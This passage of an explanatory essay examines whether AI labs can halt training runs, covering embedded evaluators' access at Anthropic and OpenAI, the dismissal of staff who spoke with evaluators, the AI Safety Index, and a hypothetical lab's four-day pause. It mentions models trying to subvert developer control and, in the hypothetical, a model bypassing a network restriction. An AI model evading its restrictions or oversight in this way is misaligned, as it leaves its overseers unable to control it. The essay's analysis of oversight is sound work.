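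Anthropic's other evaluators don't all have these rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for Faculty's assessment and was already running a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess.

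OpenAI named its four evaluators a month later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and lab | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to an employee's | Narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest RL run, and later the monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records for that run | Less than METR had proposed |
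| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months, with agreed models, code and data | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

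These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable". Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also objects that assessors may talk freely only to approved staff, because other colleagues often point out what an investigator has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

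Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an assessment isn't independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Zvi Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but considers it a retreat from Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

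Some of the restrictions have a reasonable purpose. An evaluator holds secrets that rivals and hackers want, and METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may still withhold data because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it decides when those exceptions apply.

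As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, two unnamed people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over the full text of reports. METR then got much looser terms at Anthropic, so the evaluators' resistance may have worked.

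Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who even partly believe his account will be more careful in interviews, and evaluators won't know what they left out.

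### Whether evaluators can halt anything

None of the published terms lets an evaluator halt a run or a release. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank inspector works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

Transluce has the clearest route to a body with power, because its full, unredacted findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. That is useful for a slow problem but much too late for a fast one, since Transluce's six weeks were due to start in early December. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about development.

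It isn't obvious that evaluators should be able to halt work. An evaluator who has ordered a halt has a stake in justifying it, and labs would hesitate to let in people who could stop their largest run. A weaker right might be enough. An evaluator who found the Friday-night logs could call the same on-duty officer as the researcher, and the officer would have to halt the run or record a reason for refusing.

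The evaluators' published plans mostly concern models and monitoring, so their work should show more about whether OpenAI notices a problem than about what happens next. Even those results may be limited, since Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results apply outside the specific settings tested. Timing how long staff take to halt a job would be simpler, and an evaluator already in the building could do it.

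A court may uncover more than an evaluator can, because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, including any in which a manager asked whether a halt could be delayed. California sued OpenAI in November, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

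### The AI Safety Index

People with no access to a lab can use the AI Safety Index to compare companies. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade companies from public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in the index across six areas, covering much more than published frameworks.

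Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the July 2025 edition, a C+, partly for its governance as a public benefit corporation. The institute found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so after press reports about its restrictive exit agreements. Google DeepMind objected that the index didn't take account of all the company's safety work.

That objection applies to any score based on public information. A lab that holds monthly drills without disclosing them gets the same grade as a lab that holds none. But the lab can fix this by publishing the results, so the objection is a weaker excuse for a low grade than it seems. A bigger limitation for judging whether a lab could stop is that the July 2025 grades came before the pauses of 2026. A published whistleblowing policy also doesn't show that the lab follows it.

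### Assessing an invented lab

Suppose a lab has published a good policy that commits it to pause training if a model crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. The policy names a safety officer who may halt any run. The lab has never held a drill. In March it paused one RL run for four days after the model bypassed a network restriction, and it described the pause in a blog post a month later.

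The pause is the strongest evidence here, so its cost is worth estimating. If the lab spends $30 billion a year on computing and the run used 5% of that, four idle days wasted:

$30 billion × 0.05 × 4/365 ≈ $16 million

That is about 0.05% of the yearly budget. The lab also released its next model on the date it had promised. Perhaps nobody senior had any reason to object.

| Question | What an outsider knows | Where the evidence runs out |
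|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | One RL run | Whether the lab could stop hundreds of agents at once, or a model its own staff rely on |
| Who may stop it, and over whose objections? | The officer, on paper | Whether the officer ordered the March pause, and whether the chief executive could have reversed it |
| What evidence justifies a halt? | A capability threshold, and in practice a breach of a network restriction | Whether a less obvious sign would have been enough |
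| Whose knowledge counts? | Somebody's report, or a monitor's alert, led to a halt | Who noticed first, and how many earlier warnings managers dismissed |
| Who bears the cost of a halt? | The company lost about $16 million | What happened to the person who raised the alarm |
| Who decides when the run can resume? | Someone restarted it after four days | Who that was, and what had to be true first |

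The March pause didn't test the promise in the policy, so the policy helps less than it appears to. The model had not crossed a capability threshold, so the staff who paused the run were using their judgement, or a rule that outsiders haven't seen. That is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that people at the lab will stop for a reason nobody listed.

The absence of drills is a reason to doubt that the officer could stop a project. A stop that nobody has practised may fail for simple reasons, such as an out-of-date phone number. The March pause might have revealed such faults, but only if it was urgent, and the blog post doesn't give the time between the first alert and the halt.

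An outsider can fairly conclude that this lab can halt one run for a few days when its managers agree, but can't tell whether it could halt its largest run for a month while a rival caught up.

The lab could fill several of these gaps with little effort. It could publish who ordered the March pause, who approved the restart and how long each step took. It could also let an outside evaluator run an unannounced drill on a Friday night and publish the result. A month-long pause is harder to test with a drill, because people would know that the drill was going to end.
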